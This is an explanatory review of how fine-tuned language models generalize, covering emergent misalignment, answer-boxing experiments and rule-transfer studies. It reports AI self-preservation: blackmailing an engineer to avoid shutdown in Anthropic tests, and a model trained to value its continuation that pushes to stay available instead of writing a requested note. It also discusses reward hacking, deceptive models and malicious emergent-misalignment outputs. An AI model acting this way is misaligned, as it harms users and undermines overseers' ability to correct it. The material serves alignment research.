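# All-or-nothing versus graded generalization in fine-tuned language models

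## What it means for a trained behavior to transfer completely, partly or not at all

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers use it to give a model a tone, a skill or an answer format. They usually hope the new behavior will also appear on questions outside the dataset, though sometimes they hope it will not. A trained behavior transfers when it appears on inputs unlike the training inputs, and this transfer can be complete, partial or absent.

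In some experiments, transfer is all-or-nothing, or bimodal, meaning that the results cluster near zero and near the maximum, with few in between. In others it is graded, meaning that the results take intermediate values and change smoothly as conditions change. The label depends on what the researchers compared, because a model can be all-or-nothing on individual prompts and still show a graded average over a whole topic.

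### Fine-tuning, LoRA and the seed

A language model consists of weights, billions of numbers arranged in matrices. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts paired with the responses they want, and an optimizer adjusts the weights step by step to make those responses more probable.

Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021), trains far fewer parameters. It keeps an original d × k weight matrix W₀ fixed and trains two smaller matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × k), where the rank r is small. For an input x, the layer then computes W₀x + BAx, with a constant scaling factor on the second term. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 32, this means training about 262,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million. Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero at first and the model begins with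 its original behavior.

Those random starting values are one reason two runs of the same recipe can end differently. A number called the seed fixes the random choices in a training run. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the seed sets the starting values of A and the order of the training examples, while the data, settings and number of steps stay the same. The benchmark in that paper had 1,000 items, which implies a sampling error of about 3.4 percentage points either way. The variation from retraining alone was roughly twice as large.

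### Emergent misalignment

The best-known case of unexpected transfer is emergent misalignment. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security holes, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues give examples in which the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for the eradication of humanity. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and also obtained it from incorrect advice on subjects including health, law and car maintenance. Correct advice on the same subjects did not produce it. The cause is still disputed. Proposed explanations include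 a "misaligned persona" already latent in the model that the training strengthens, the intent that the training data imply, and properties of the training process itself. The effect also varies in strength, and Li, Dai and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) that it is weaker on prompts that the original model represents as further from the training data.

### Domains and behavior rates

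A prompt is in-domain if the fine-tuning data contain prompts of its kind, and out-of-domain otherwise. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) uses the same distinction. A request for malware is in-domain for a model that learned from insecure code, even though it looks like a general test of safety. Domingues and colleagues therefore sort their test items into 15 subject categories and, for each fine-tuned model, drop the items whose category matches the training data. Otherwise, an evaluation could count a reworded version of the trained task as transfer.

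The behavior rate is the share of sampled responses to a prompt, or to a set of prompts, that show the behavior. If three of ten responses to a prompt contain unsafe advice, the rate for that prompt is 30%. Another language model usually judges each response. Domingues and colleagues, following the convention of Betley and colleagues, use a scale from 0 (worst behavior) to 100 (full alignment) and count a coherent response as misaligned if it scores below 30.

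Some apparent all-or-nothing results can come from that cutoff rather than from the model. If fine-tuning moved every response from a score of 35 to 25, the responses would be only slightly worse, but the behavior rate would jump from 0% to 100%, because the rate counts only which side of the cutoff each response falls on.

### How a model's scores become a response

Language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so a token with logit zᵢ gets the probability exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

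*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with a vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax converts them to probabilities of 44%, 33%, 15% and 8%.

Greedy decoding always chooses the most probable next token, here "all". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it picks "all" 44% of the time and "the" 33% of the time. Temperature is a number that the logits are divided by before softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 59%, at 0.1 it reaches 95%, and as the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

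Greedy decoding can make a gradual change look all-or-nothing. The logit for "all" is only 0.3 higher than the logit for "the", its strongest competitor. If fine-tuning narrowed that gap and then slightly reversed it, the sampled frequencies would change by a few percentage points at a time, while the greedy output would switch from always "all" to always "the".

Each chosen token joins the text from which the model computes the next one, so a single early choice can determine much of what follows. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe a toy customer-service agent that has a 64% probability of looking up the order next and a 20% probability of escalating the case. The agent always looks up the order under greedy decoding, but under sampling it escalates about one case in five, and the rest of the conversation then goes differently.

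Greedy decoding gives exactly the same response each time only if the weights, the prompt and the numerical details of the computation stay fixed. On a commercial service, the way the provider groups requests can change the probabilities slightly. Apart from that variation, each prompt has only one response, so the measured rate of a behavior on a single prompt can only be 0% or 100%, and the evaluation cannot detect a behavior that would appear in a third of sampled responses.

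### The five levels

The smallest unit for measuring transfer is one prompt, sampled repeatedly. A single response either shows the behavior or does not, but the probability that the prompt elicits it can take any value from 0 to 1, as Jones, Tong and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). Transfer is all-or-nothing at this level when that probability is at or very near 0 or 1. A prompt that appears never to elicit the behavior may still do so once in several hundred attempts. Jones and colleagues found many prompts with probabilities below 1% but above zero, including requests for dangerous information that the model usually refused.

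A behavior can be more likely on some prompts than on others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) call emergent misalignment "broad (yet uneven)". They sampled 50 or 100 responses to each question, and harmlessness scores ranged from 73 out of 100 on some questions to 99 on others. This pattern is graded, because an all-or-nothing pattern would put some questions at the bottom of the scale and the rest at the top.

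A domain is a set of prompts on one subject, and its rate is an average over them. A model that learned to give unsafe medical advice might give unsafe cooking advice always, never or some of the time. A domain can have an intermediate rate even if every prompt in it is all-or-nothing. For example, if 30 of 100 cooking questions always draw unsafe advice and the other 70 never do, the domain's rate is 30%. If ten more questions then switch one by one, the rate rises gradually to 40%.

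Training runs can also differ when only the random seed changes. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports on five runs for each combination of model and dataset. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model was fine-tuned on Dolly, an ordinary instruction-following dataset, and its harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across runs. Every run made the model more harmful than the original. Runs can also fall into two separate clusters, a possibility that Zhao, Qin and colleagues examine in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026). The average may then not be close to the result of any single run.

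The last level is time within training. Developers save checkpoints, copies of the model at successive steps, and a behavior may appear between two neighboring checkpoints or build up over hundreds of steps. Training lowers the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training responses. In most of the cases Zhang and colleagues examined, misalignment grew logarithmically as the loss fell. This suggests gradual growth, although they also saw fluctuations, and in some cases the loss dropped fast and then leveled off.

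Small jumps between checkpoints prove little. In *Signal and Noise* (2025), a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a science test varied by up to 1.7 percentage points across its final 30 checkpoints. The checkpoint from which fine-tuning starts can matter more. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes applying the same insecure-code fine-tuning to different checkpoints from pre-training, the original training on large amounts of text. Some models became more misaligned and others slightly safer. The direction changed repeatedly from checkpoint to checkpoint, so a researcher who tested only one could have reported either result.

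### Three ways to reach a rate of 50%

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model and tests it for an unwanted behavior by sampling ten responses to each of 100 prompts. If 500 of the 1,000 responses show the behavior, the rate is 50%. The developer could also train the model twice with different seeds, run the same test on both models and average the results. Three quite different situations would produce the same 50% rate.

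| Where the 50% comes from | One prompt, ten responses | The 100 prompts within a run | Two runs compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the prompts always show the behavior | 10 of 10, or 0 of 10 | 50 prompts at 100%, 50 at 0% | 50% and 50% |
| Every prompt shows it half the time | About 5 of 10 | All prompts near 50% | 50% and 50% |
| One run always shows it, the other never | 10 of 10 in one run, 0 of 10 in the other | All prompts alike | 100% and 0% |

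A larger test set would not distinguish the top two rows. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the total variance of a score into the variance between questions and the average variance between repeated answers to the same question. If a response scores 1 when it shows the behavior and 0 when it does not, the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in both rows. All of that variance is between prompts when half the prompts always show the behavior, and between repeated answers when every prompt shows it half the time. With only one response per prompt, the developer would see about fifty ones and fifty zeros in either case. Ten responses per prompt would distinguish the two cases, because a prompt with a true rate of 50% has only about a 0.2% chance of giving ten identical results.

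If half the prompts always show the behavior and the rest never do, a user who asks one of the affected questions will get it every time they ask. This is fairly convenient for the developer, who can reproduce the fault and may find that the affected prompts share a topic or phrase that a filter or further training could target. However, the 50% figure depends on the mix of prompts in the test. If affected prompts make up 2% of real traffic, users will see the behavior in 2% of responses.

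If a model shows the behavior half the time on every prompt, the behavior can appear on any topic. A user who asks the same question three times has an 87.5% chance of seeing it at least once. But a filter that rejects bad responses and requests new ones will find a good one within five tries about 97% of the time. If the model instead always shows the behavior on some prompts and never on others, the same filter would never succeed on the affected prompts.

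Two of the measures that Jones and colleagues define show when a developer needs to distinguish these situations. The first is the share of prompts whose probability of eliciting the behavior exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 90%, that share is 50% if half the prompts always elicit the behavior and 0% if every prompt elicits it half the time. The second is the chance of at least one bad response when a model answers n different prompts once each. For prompts drawn at random, it is 1 − 0.5ⁿ in both situations, or 99.9% for ten prompts. The difference doesn't matter to a developer who worries about a single catastrophic response, but a developer who has to repair the model needs to know which situation applies.

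When the 50% is an average over two runs, the one model the developer releases will show the behavior always or never, not half the time. The developer therefore has to test the exact checkpoint to be released, and can discard the bad run. The good result is weak evidence about the next version, since retraining on the same data with a new seed might bring the behavior back. Two runs are also too few to estimate how often that would happen. Even if only one run in ten went wrong, two runs would split one and one 18% of the time.

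## Training a model to box its answers

Rates like these are easier to interpret when a program can recognize the behavior without a judge. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) studied whether a model writes its final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a frame around a mathematical result. They fine-tuned a model on boxed answers to math problems and then counted how often it boxed its answers to questions about gifts, food or technical help. The rate ranged from about 10% to about 97%, and changing one sentence in the training responses accounted for most of that range.

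GPT-4.1 wrote the 150 arithmetic and algebra problems in the training data, each with a short worked solution. One problem asks how many pencils Sara has after buying three packs of eight, and its solution ends with 24 in a box. De la Fuente and Conmy used LoRA to fine-tune the open model Qwen3-4B for ten passes through this data, and they repeated each run with three seeds. Their test set has 50 prompts in each of eight domains. The main result excludes math and covers the other seven domains, including advice, factual questions and choices between two options. A response counts as boxed only if it contains a complete box with something in it.

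Boxing answers stands in for properties that a developer might want in every response, such as a customer-service assistant always saying which company it works for. The box itself isn't useful in a reply that suggests gift ideas.

After training on the boxed solutions alone, the model boxed 10.3% of its answers to non-math prompts. When De la Fuente and Conmy added the sentence "I always put my final answer in `\boxed{}`" to the start of every training response and changed nothing else, the rate rose to 94.5%. They also tried sentences that do not mention boxing.

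| What the training responses contained | Boxing rate on non-math prompts |
|---|---|
| Boxed math solutions only | 10.3% |
| The same, after one of several other neutral sentences | 21.5–24.7% |
| The same, after "I always put my full effort into every question" | 44.5% |
| The same, after "This is one question from a larger set of problems" | 62.5% |
| The same, after the sentence about boxing | 94.5% |
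| The sentence about boxing, with no training loss on the boxed answer | 97.4% |

The paper and its appendices report only averages and some standard deviations across seeds, not rates for individual prompts, domains or seeds. Because no rate can exceed 100%, an average of 94.5% means that each of the three runs reached at least 83.5%, and each of the seven domains, which are about equal in size, reached at least about 61%. Transfer was therefore close to complete in every run and substantial in every domain. The 10.3% average is harder to interpret, because the model may have boxed about one answer in ten in every domain, or about 70% of the answers in one domain and none in the other six.

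### How one sentence can settle a response

De la Fuente and Conmy propose that the boxing sentence has its effect because the model tends to continue consistently with what it has already written. Once the model has written that it boxes its final answers, that sentence can work much like an instruction from the user.

On this account, the boxing rate depends on three probabilities. Let q be the chance that the model writes the sentence, a the chance of a box if it does, and b the chance of a box if it does not. Then

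P(box) = q·a + (1 − q)·b.

Suppose that a is 98% and b is 10%. As q rises from 0 to 1, the boxing rate climbs smoothly from 10% to 98%, passing 54% when q is one half. Each response is nearly decided after its first sentence, when its chance of ending in a box is 98% if the model has committed and 10% if it hasn't. The chance of committing is still graded, although greedy decoding would hide this.

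These values of a and b are illustrative. De la Fuente and Conmy do not report how often the fine-tuned model writes the sentence when it answers non-math prompts, which would test their account most directly.

Other experiments show that a few tokens can have this much influence. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, took a response from GPT-3.5, replaced each token in turn with other likely ones, and sampled new continuations. For one trivia question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where the outcomes converged on a wrong answer, Mia Sara.

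Training can also work mainly by changing how a response begins. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) tested Olmo-3-7B, which had been through only pre-training and a later stage of similar training. They supplied the first two tokens of each response, a period with two line breaks and then "Okay". Accuracy on a set of 500 math problems rose from 42% to 78% without any change to the model's weights. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, brought the same model to 75%. It raised the probability of the useful opening from 0.14 to 0.65, and after that opening, the original and trained models mostly predicted the same tokens when given the same preceding text. Fine-tuning on the boxing sentence may act in a similar way. All 150 training responses begin with the same words, whatever the problem, so the model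 is likely to learn to begin any response with them.

### What the follow-up tests rule out

A model might settle on an answer before it writes anything that reveals it. If so, the boxing sentence would result from the choice to box rather than cause it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, observed a gap between settling on an answer and stating it in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later release built on the same base model as Qwen3-4B. They asked it, for example, whether the sum of four numbers was even, and had it write several lines before its verdict. At each token they calculated the probabilities of the two verdicts. The model's preference settled an average of 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict appeared, depending on the version of the task.

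De la Fuente and Conmy tested the sentence's influence by prefilling it, which means starting the response with it and letting the model write the rest. This made the model more likely to box its answer, though they do not say by how much. The sentence is therefore more than a by-product, since they inserted it regardless of what the model would have written. The test does not show that the sentence accounts for the whole rise from 10.3% to 94.5%.

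They also prefilled instructions such as "box math only" in six larger open models that had not been fine-tuned to box answers. Instructions to box a category increased boxing in that category in all six models. Instructions not to box worked less reliably, and some models still boxed math answers after a "not math" prefill.

One run excluded the boxed answer from the loss to test whether the model needs direct practice at writing boxes. The model still trained on the sentence and the worked solution, but not on the box or its contents. It boxed 97.4% of non-math answers, three points more than with full training, though De la Fuente and Conmy do not read the difference as an improvement. Direct practice is therefore unnecessary, as one would expect if the model learns to state the policy and can already follow it.

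Another experiment tested whether the reason has to come first. The training responses contained paraphrases of it, placed equally often in each of the first five sentences. The boxing rate was 95.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points across three seeds, so transfer does not depend on one fixed opening. Commitment within a response is still a possible explanation, because even a reason in the fourth sentence can come before a box at the end. The result is not directly comparable with the 94.5%, since this experiment used a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, and 750 training examples.

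Models do not always continue consistently with what they have written. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) fixed a model's answer to one yes-or-no question, such as whether chess is a sport, and measured how its answer to another question about chess changed. Across 22 open models, the size of the shift varied with the pair of questions, and sometimes a "yes" made the next "yes" less likely. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, adding a fixed amount of the internal signal that a "yes" leaves behind pushed the second answer toward "no" on 96% of questions. A promise to box an answer is much more directly related to what follows than an opinion about chess is, so its effect is probably stronger and more reliable. After a vaguer sentence, the chance of a box could take any value.

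### Neutral sentences and partial transfer

Across training conditions, the average boxing rate is graded. The first and last results of the main comparison, 10.3% and 94.5%, suggest that the model learns either to box math answers or to box all answers, depending on the stated reason. But the results for the neutral sentences, which fall between these two rates, are hard to reconcile with such a switch. "This is one question from a larger set of problems" doesn't mention boxes, yet it closed about 62% of the gap between the two rates. Other sentences closed between 13% and 41% of it.

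De la Fuente and Conmy say they cannot explain the 62.5%. They suggest the sentence may not be fully neutral, because a model that calls a request for gift ideas one of a set of "problems" may treat it as something with a formatted answer. That would help explain why this sentence did best, but it would do little to explain the 44.5% for a sentence about effort.

Another possible explanation is that the neutral sentence became a cue for a box, because every training response that began with it ended in one. Wang and colleagues showed that an arbitrary word can become a cue. They trained an earlier checkpoint of Olmo-3-7B on data in which they had replaced every "okay" with "chicken". When they then supplied an opening with "Chicken", the model reached 37.2% accuracy on the math problems, compared with 2.4% when it was trained on the unedited data.

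Fixed text elsewhere in the training data can also affect how far a behavior spreads. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and a Llama model under 15 system prompts, the instructions a developer places before the user's message. They trained four behaviors, including mentioning goblins. Behaviors learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to other system prompts, while those learned under some other prompts stayed mostly confined to the prompt used in training. The parallel with boxing is loose, because a developer supplies the system prompt and can remove it, whereas a model that writes its own cue can carry it into any domain.

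If the association account is right, the 62.5% boxing rate could arise in two ways. Using the earlier illustrative numbers, the model might write the neutral sentence in about 60% of its responses and box nearly all of those. Or it might write the sentence every time and box 62.5% of its answers. In the first case, whether a response will box its answer is usually almost settled after one sentence, while in the second it is still uncertain. Comparing the boxing rates of responses with and without the sentence would help distinguish these cases, but the paper does not report them. The average also doesn't show whether the model boxes nearly every answer in some domains and few in others.

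### Reasons and examples in more complex behaviors

The boxing experiment is a small-scale test of an idea from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted to stop Anthropic's model Claude from harming people to reach its goals in fictional scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time across three such tests. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant passed up similar opportunities reduced the rate only to 15%. When the transcripts also showed the assistant reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. The assistant behaved well in both sets of transcripts, so the difference came from what it wrote about its choices.

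The most efficient dataset was quite unlike the tests. In it, users ask for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, and the assistant neither uses tools nor faces a dilemma itself. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as roughly 85 million tokens of transcripts modeled on the tests. As a last step in preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written description of the values it wants Claude to have. Skipping that step raised the rate of misbehavior from 1% to 19%. But a rewrite can improve a response in many ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of giving reasons. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully explain why several of their methods work.

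The sentence about boxing states a policy without justifying it, and de la Fuente and Conmy call it a deliberately weak analogue of Anthropic's training. They therefore also trained Qwen3.5-4B to show concern for animals and, separately, to value its own continued operation. For each behavior they compared three versions of the training responses: a first draft by GPT-4.1, a rewrite with more explicit reasons, and a "stripped" version that kept the recommendation but gave ordinary practical reasons for it. For example, all three responses to a question about a harmless spider recommend moving it outdoors, but the rewrite gives the reason that spiders may have experiences that matter morally, while the stripped version mentions mess and pest control.

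A judge model scored concern for animals from 0 to 5 on 200 new prompts. Models trained on the first drafts or the rewrites scored higher than both the original model and the one trained on stripped responses. They still gave normal answers to coding and factual questions, where animals were irrelevant. In a related comparison, training on GPT-4.1's rewrites gave an average score of 2.03. This average doesn't necessarily reflect mild concern on every prompt, because 60 of the 200 were coding or factual questions.

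For self-preservation, another model played the user in 36 scenarios about shutdown or replacement, and a judge scored each conversation from 1 to 10. The rewrites again produced the strongest self-preservation. In one conversation that scored an 8, the model was acting as a university help desk, and the user repeatedly asked for a short incident note. The model instead recommended keeping itself available during an account migration. The stripped responses still argued for continued operation on practical grounds, such as the cost of switching systems, so the experiment compares different kinds of reasons, not responses with and without reasons. The paper gives only averages over the 36 scenarios, so the increase could be small in every scenario or large in a few, and converting the scores to yes-or-no labels would not show which.

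## Training data that fits two different rules

The boxed math solutions fit two rules, "box the answer to a math problem" and "box every answer". A researcher can tell which one the model follows only by asking it about something other than math. Xu, Westover, Hebbar and colleagues (2026), in the series *Considerations in diffuse control*, ran many experiments on this kind of ambiguity. They took a model that already followed one rule, trained it on prompts where a second rule would give the same responses, and tested it on prompts where the two rules would give different responses. The model kept the first rule in some settings and switched to the second in others, and small changes to the prompts could reverse the result.

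Xu and colleagues ran the experiments because they were worried about deceptive models. A model might behave well on every prompt its developers can train on, but badly on prompts they cannot reproduce. More training on the good behavior never directly penalizes the bad behavior, but might still remove it. The experiments were meant to find out when that happens. Most of them used an ordinary released model with no hidden goals, usually Qwen 235B, and harmless instructions about language or style as stand-ins.

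### The language tag

In one experiment, each training prompt begins "Please respond according to the metadata", followed by a tag that sets the language to English and an ordinary question, such as how to make a cake. An English answer fits both "follow the language tag" and "always speak English". The test prompts set the language to Spanish instead, so an English answer fits only the second rule. Qwen followed the tag before training, but after training on English-tagged prompts alone, it answered the Spanish-tagged ones in English.

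Before training, Qwen already behaved as intended on at least 95% of the training prompts, and training did not raise that share. The training responses came from a different model, which also obeyed the Spanish tag. Training therefore gave Qwen a behavior that neither model had at the start.

Xu and colleagues count this as transfer. When a setting does not transfer, the model keeps following the tag, which is usually what a user would want.

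The experiments compared three kinds of training. In off-policy fine-tuning, the model learns from responses written by another model, such as GPT-4o-mini. In self-distillation, it learns from its own responses. In reinforcement learning, it earns rewards for its own responses. All three could cause transfer, but off-policy fine-tuning did so most often.

### When a run counts as transfer

"Steps to transfer" is the number of training steps it takes for the initial behavior to fall to 50% on the test prompts. In the language example, Qwen reaches that point when it follows the Spanish tag half the time.

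The model must also stay competent, since a model badly damaged by training would stop following the tag too. Xu and colleagues first required a trained model to keep more than 90% of its original performance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. But MMLU answers are very short, so a model could pass even if it had lost its ability to reason at length or follow complicated instructions. After a reader's criticism, they also applied the 90% threshold to Olympiads, which measures reasoning on hard problems, and FollowBench, which measures instruction-following.

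Self-distillation looked better relative to the other methods under the stricter rule because it damages a model's capabilities less. The other main findings stayed the same.

### Flags, varied values and wording

The pattern is most regular in flag settings, where every prompt states both rules and then gives a value that selects one of them. For example, a prompt may ask the model to write like a seven-year-old if x is below 0.9 and like an academic otherwise. If every training prompt has x below 0.9, Qwen learns to write like a child regardless of x. This happened in almost all the flag settings, including versions that used the year 2025 or 2026 in place of x. Mixing in general instruction-following examples did not prevent it, even when they made up 90% of the training data.

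Xu and colleagues also rewrote flag settings as direct instructions. In one flag setting, the value of x decides whether the model should write a haiku or refuse. In the rewritten version, the training prompts ask it to refuse and the test prompts ask it to write the haiku. The flag versions were much more likely to transfer. They had created the flag versions for an earlier project, before they thought of this distinction, so they could not have chosen them to produce the difference. However, they did not choose the full set of settings at random, and they warn against treating its transfer rates as absolute measurements.

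Varying the values in training makes transfer much less likely. If the language tag alternates between English, French and German, the model has to read the tag to answer correctly, and it then also follows a Spanish tag, which it never saw in training. But alternating between English, British English and Scottish English does not stop the model from answering in English when the tag is Spanish, because a model that always answers in some kind of English is nearly right on every training prompt.

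| Training prompts ask for | Test prompts ask for | Does the trained behavior transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| English | Spanish | Yes |
| Spanish | English | No |
| English, French or German | Spanish | No |
| English, British English or Scottish English | Spanish | Yes |
| A mention of plants | A mention of animals | Yes |
| A mention of elephants | A mention of cats | No |

The reversal between English and Spanish is harder to explain. Qwen probably saw far more English than Spanish in its original training, but Xu and colleagues call this an unsatisfying, after-the-fact explanation. A fixed preference for English also would not fit all their results. In a flag setting where the whole instruction was in Spanish, training at a high learning rate pushed Qwen toward answering in Spanish whatever the flag's value. In another setting, which combined a language with an instruction to write in capitals,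 training toward Spanish transferred only when the system prompt was in Spanish.

When a flag selected between elephants and cats, training Qwen on the elephant value made it mention elephants even when the flag was set to cats, so this pair of animals does not in itself prevent transfer. The elephant behavior failed to transfer only when the prompts named the animal directly. Nobody has explained why plants and animals give different results under the same direct wording.

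The clearest demonstration of sensitivity to wording came from changing only the test prompt. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen 30B, on 1,073 examples of reward hacking, which means exploiting the way a task is graded instead of doing the task properly. They used inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts openly ask for the hacking in the hope that the model will not do it unasked. This substantially reduced hacking at test time. When they expressed the request as a flag, with 0 for hacking and 1 for following the user's intentions, inoculation worked no better than training without it, and perhaps worse. Rephrasing or deleting the instruction in the test prompt made the flag version about as effective as the ordinary version. Reversing the order of the two options, or swapping the meanings of the numbers, restored part of the effect.

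Rewording the training request can also have drawbacks. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, a separate post on the same method, reports that rephrased inoculation prompts can restore good traits that the original wording suppressed, but often suppress bad traits less effectively. It attributes this to models tying what they learn to repeated cues in the prompt.

### Sharp differences between settings and jumps within a run

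Two similar curves can fall on opposite sides of a cutoff, so a sharp difference between two settings in the table does not imply that the model switches suddenly from one rule to the other in either setting.

Suppose the rate of the initial behavior decays exponentially from 100%, as exp(−t/100) in one setting and exp(−t/200) in another, where t is the number of training steps. Both curves are smooth and have the same shape, but the second takes twice as long to fall. If training stops at step 100, the model still shows its initial behavior 37% of the time in the first setting and 61% of the time in the second. With a 50% cutoff, only the first counts as transfer, although the second would cross the cutoff at about step 139.

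The capability conditions can have a similar effect. If the initial behavior disappears just after a model's MMLU performance drops below 90% of its original level, the run counts as a failure, although a slightly more robust model would have passed. "Did not transfer" can therefore mean that the behavior barely changed, that it was changing slowly, or that the model's capabilities declined too far first.

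The number of steps to transfer measures when a curve crosses 50%, not how steeply it crosses. A rate that drops from 95% to 5% between two checkpoints can cross at the same step as one that declines evenly over 200 steps. To show a jump, researchers would need closely spaced checkpoints and repeated samples from individual prompts around the crossing.

Xu and colleagues tested how much the time to reach 50% depends on chance by repeating training ten times in each of several settings, with the same examples in different random orders. The time varied more in some settings than in others, and they adopted error bars of a factor of four, slightly wider than the spread in the most variable setting. A setting that reaches 50% after 30 steps in one run might need up to 120 in another. To compare flag settings with others, they measured the initial behavior at step 64, or at the last earlier checkpoint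 that met the MMLU condition. At step 64, one of those two runs would be above 50% and the other below it, even if both changed smoothly and eventually reached the same rate.

This matters most when comparing two individual settings, such as plants and elephants. If one setting crosses the cutoff shortly before training ends, a different random order could change its label. The difference between flags and direct instructions is more reliable because it recurs across many matched pairs.

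### The effect of the learning rate

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. In an earlier post in the series, Xu and colleagues found that a rate ten times lower can need far more than ten times as many steps to have the same effect. They trained Qwen 235B at learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.001, using LoRA and batches of 32 examples.

If a high rate removes the initial behavior in S steps, a rate N times lower should take about N × S steps. But the lower rate sometimes failed to remove the behavior in 6 times that many steps, and in some settings even 50 times as many were too few. For example, if a high rate takes 20 steps, a tenth of that rate should take about 200, but it could fail after 1,200, or in some settings after 10,000. These differences are well beyond the factor of four that the researchers allow for random variation.

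At high learning rates the new behavior often took over completely, while at low rates it appeared only weakly, even after proportionally longer training. Because this compares separate runs at different learning rates, it doesn't show that the change is all-or-nothing. The behavior's frequency could still change smoothly within each run, and an intermediate learning rate might give a partial result. The comparison does show that a negative result at one learning rate is weak evidence about the others. The researchers recommend trying learning rates about ten times higher than standard before concluding that a behavior survives training.

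Transfer also depended on which model wrote the training responses, and it was less likely in smaller Qwen models. The researchers had expected larger models to hold on to their initial behavior more firmly. They are not fully certain of the size trend, because the best learning rate for these experiments may also depend on model size.

### Whether the model has simply become worse at following instructions

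In almost all of these settings, transfer means ignoring an instruction. One reader objected that the training might make models worse at following instructions in general, so that ignoring a language tag would be only one example. The reader cited Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, which reports that Qwen3-32B scored lower on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, after being fine-tuned on its own outputs. *On-Policy Distillation* attributes the drop to the model changing during training while the stored responses stay the same, so that they match its current behavior less and less.

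This would help explain why off-policy fine-tuning caused the most transfer, since another model's responses fit even less well from the start. It would also be consistent with the finding that general instruction-following examples gave no protection, because those examples also came from elsewhere.

Xu and colleagues replied that they did not expect this explanation to hold at a learning rate of 0.00005, where they had seen many cases of transfer. They conceded that some runs at high rates had lost more capability than they would like, and they tightened their conditions. To pass the new test, a fine-tuned model must keep more than 90% of its original performance on FollowBench and still fail to follow the relevant instruction at least half the time. A uniform decline in instruction-following would be too small to explain that failure rate. A decline concentrated in instructions about language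 or style could still contribute, because it may not show up in a general score.

Training on as few as ten sample answers to Olympiad problems often restored the lost performance on that test without bringing back much of the initial behavior. A separate post, *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, tentatively attributes such losses to an unfamiliar style of reasoning that the model uses poorly. A little training on unrelated data to restore the old style recovered most of the performance. If the same damage made the model ignore the tag, the repair should bring back tag-following too.

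### Regularization and a regression with two variables

Xu and colleagues discuss three explanations. In the first, they compare a flag to a linear regression input that never varies during training. Regularization, a penalty on large weights, removes the model's dependence on that input.

Take a model that predicts y as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ represents the question and x₂ the flag. Suppose the true relationship is y = 2x₁ + 3x₂, and the model starts with the correct weights, 2 and 3. Training continues only on examples with x₂ = 0, and it minimizes

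E[(y − w₁x₁ − w₂x₂)²] + λ(w₁² + w₂²),

where E is the average over the training examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. Because x₂ is always 0, w₂ has no effect on the prediction error. It appears only in the penalty, which is smallest when w₂ = 0. If x₁² averages 1 and λ is 0.01, w₁ settles at 2/1.01, or about 1.98. The model's predictions on the training examples barely change. But for a test input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, the prediction falls from 5 to 1.98, because the model now ignores the flag.

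The same regression can represent varied training data. If x₁ averages zero and is independent of x₂, then w₂ settles at 3v/(v + λ), where v is the average of x₂². When half the examples have x₂ = 0 and half have x₂ = 1, v is 0.5 and w₂ is 2.94, so the model keeps using the flag. When the two values are 0 and 0.1, v is 0.005 and w₂ drops to 1. The difference between these cases resembles the difference between three languages and three varieties of English. The result is also graded because the flag loses more influence the less it varies in training.

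Three things count against this as a full explanation of the language model results, the first being the effect of the learning rate. With x₂ fixed at 0, ordinary gradient descent multiplies w₂ by 1 − 2ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate. The weight shrinks smoothly, and dividing a small η by ten means it needs about ten times as many steps. In the Qwen experiments, however, sixty times as many steps could be too few.

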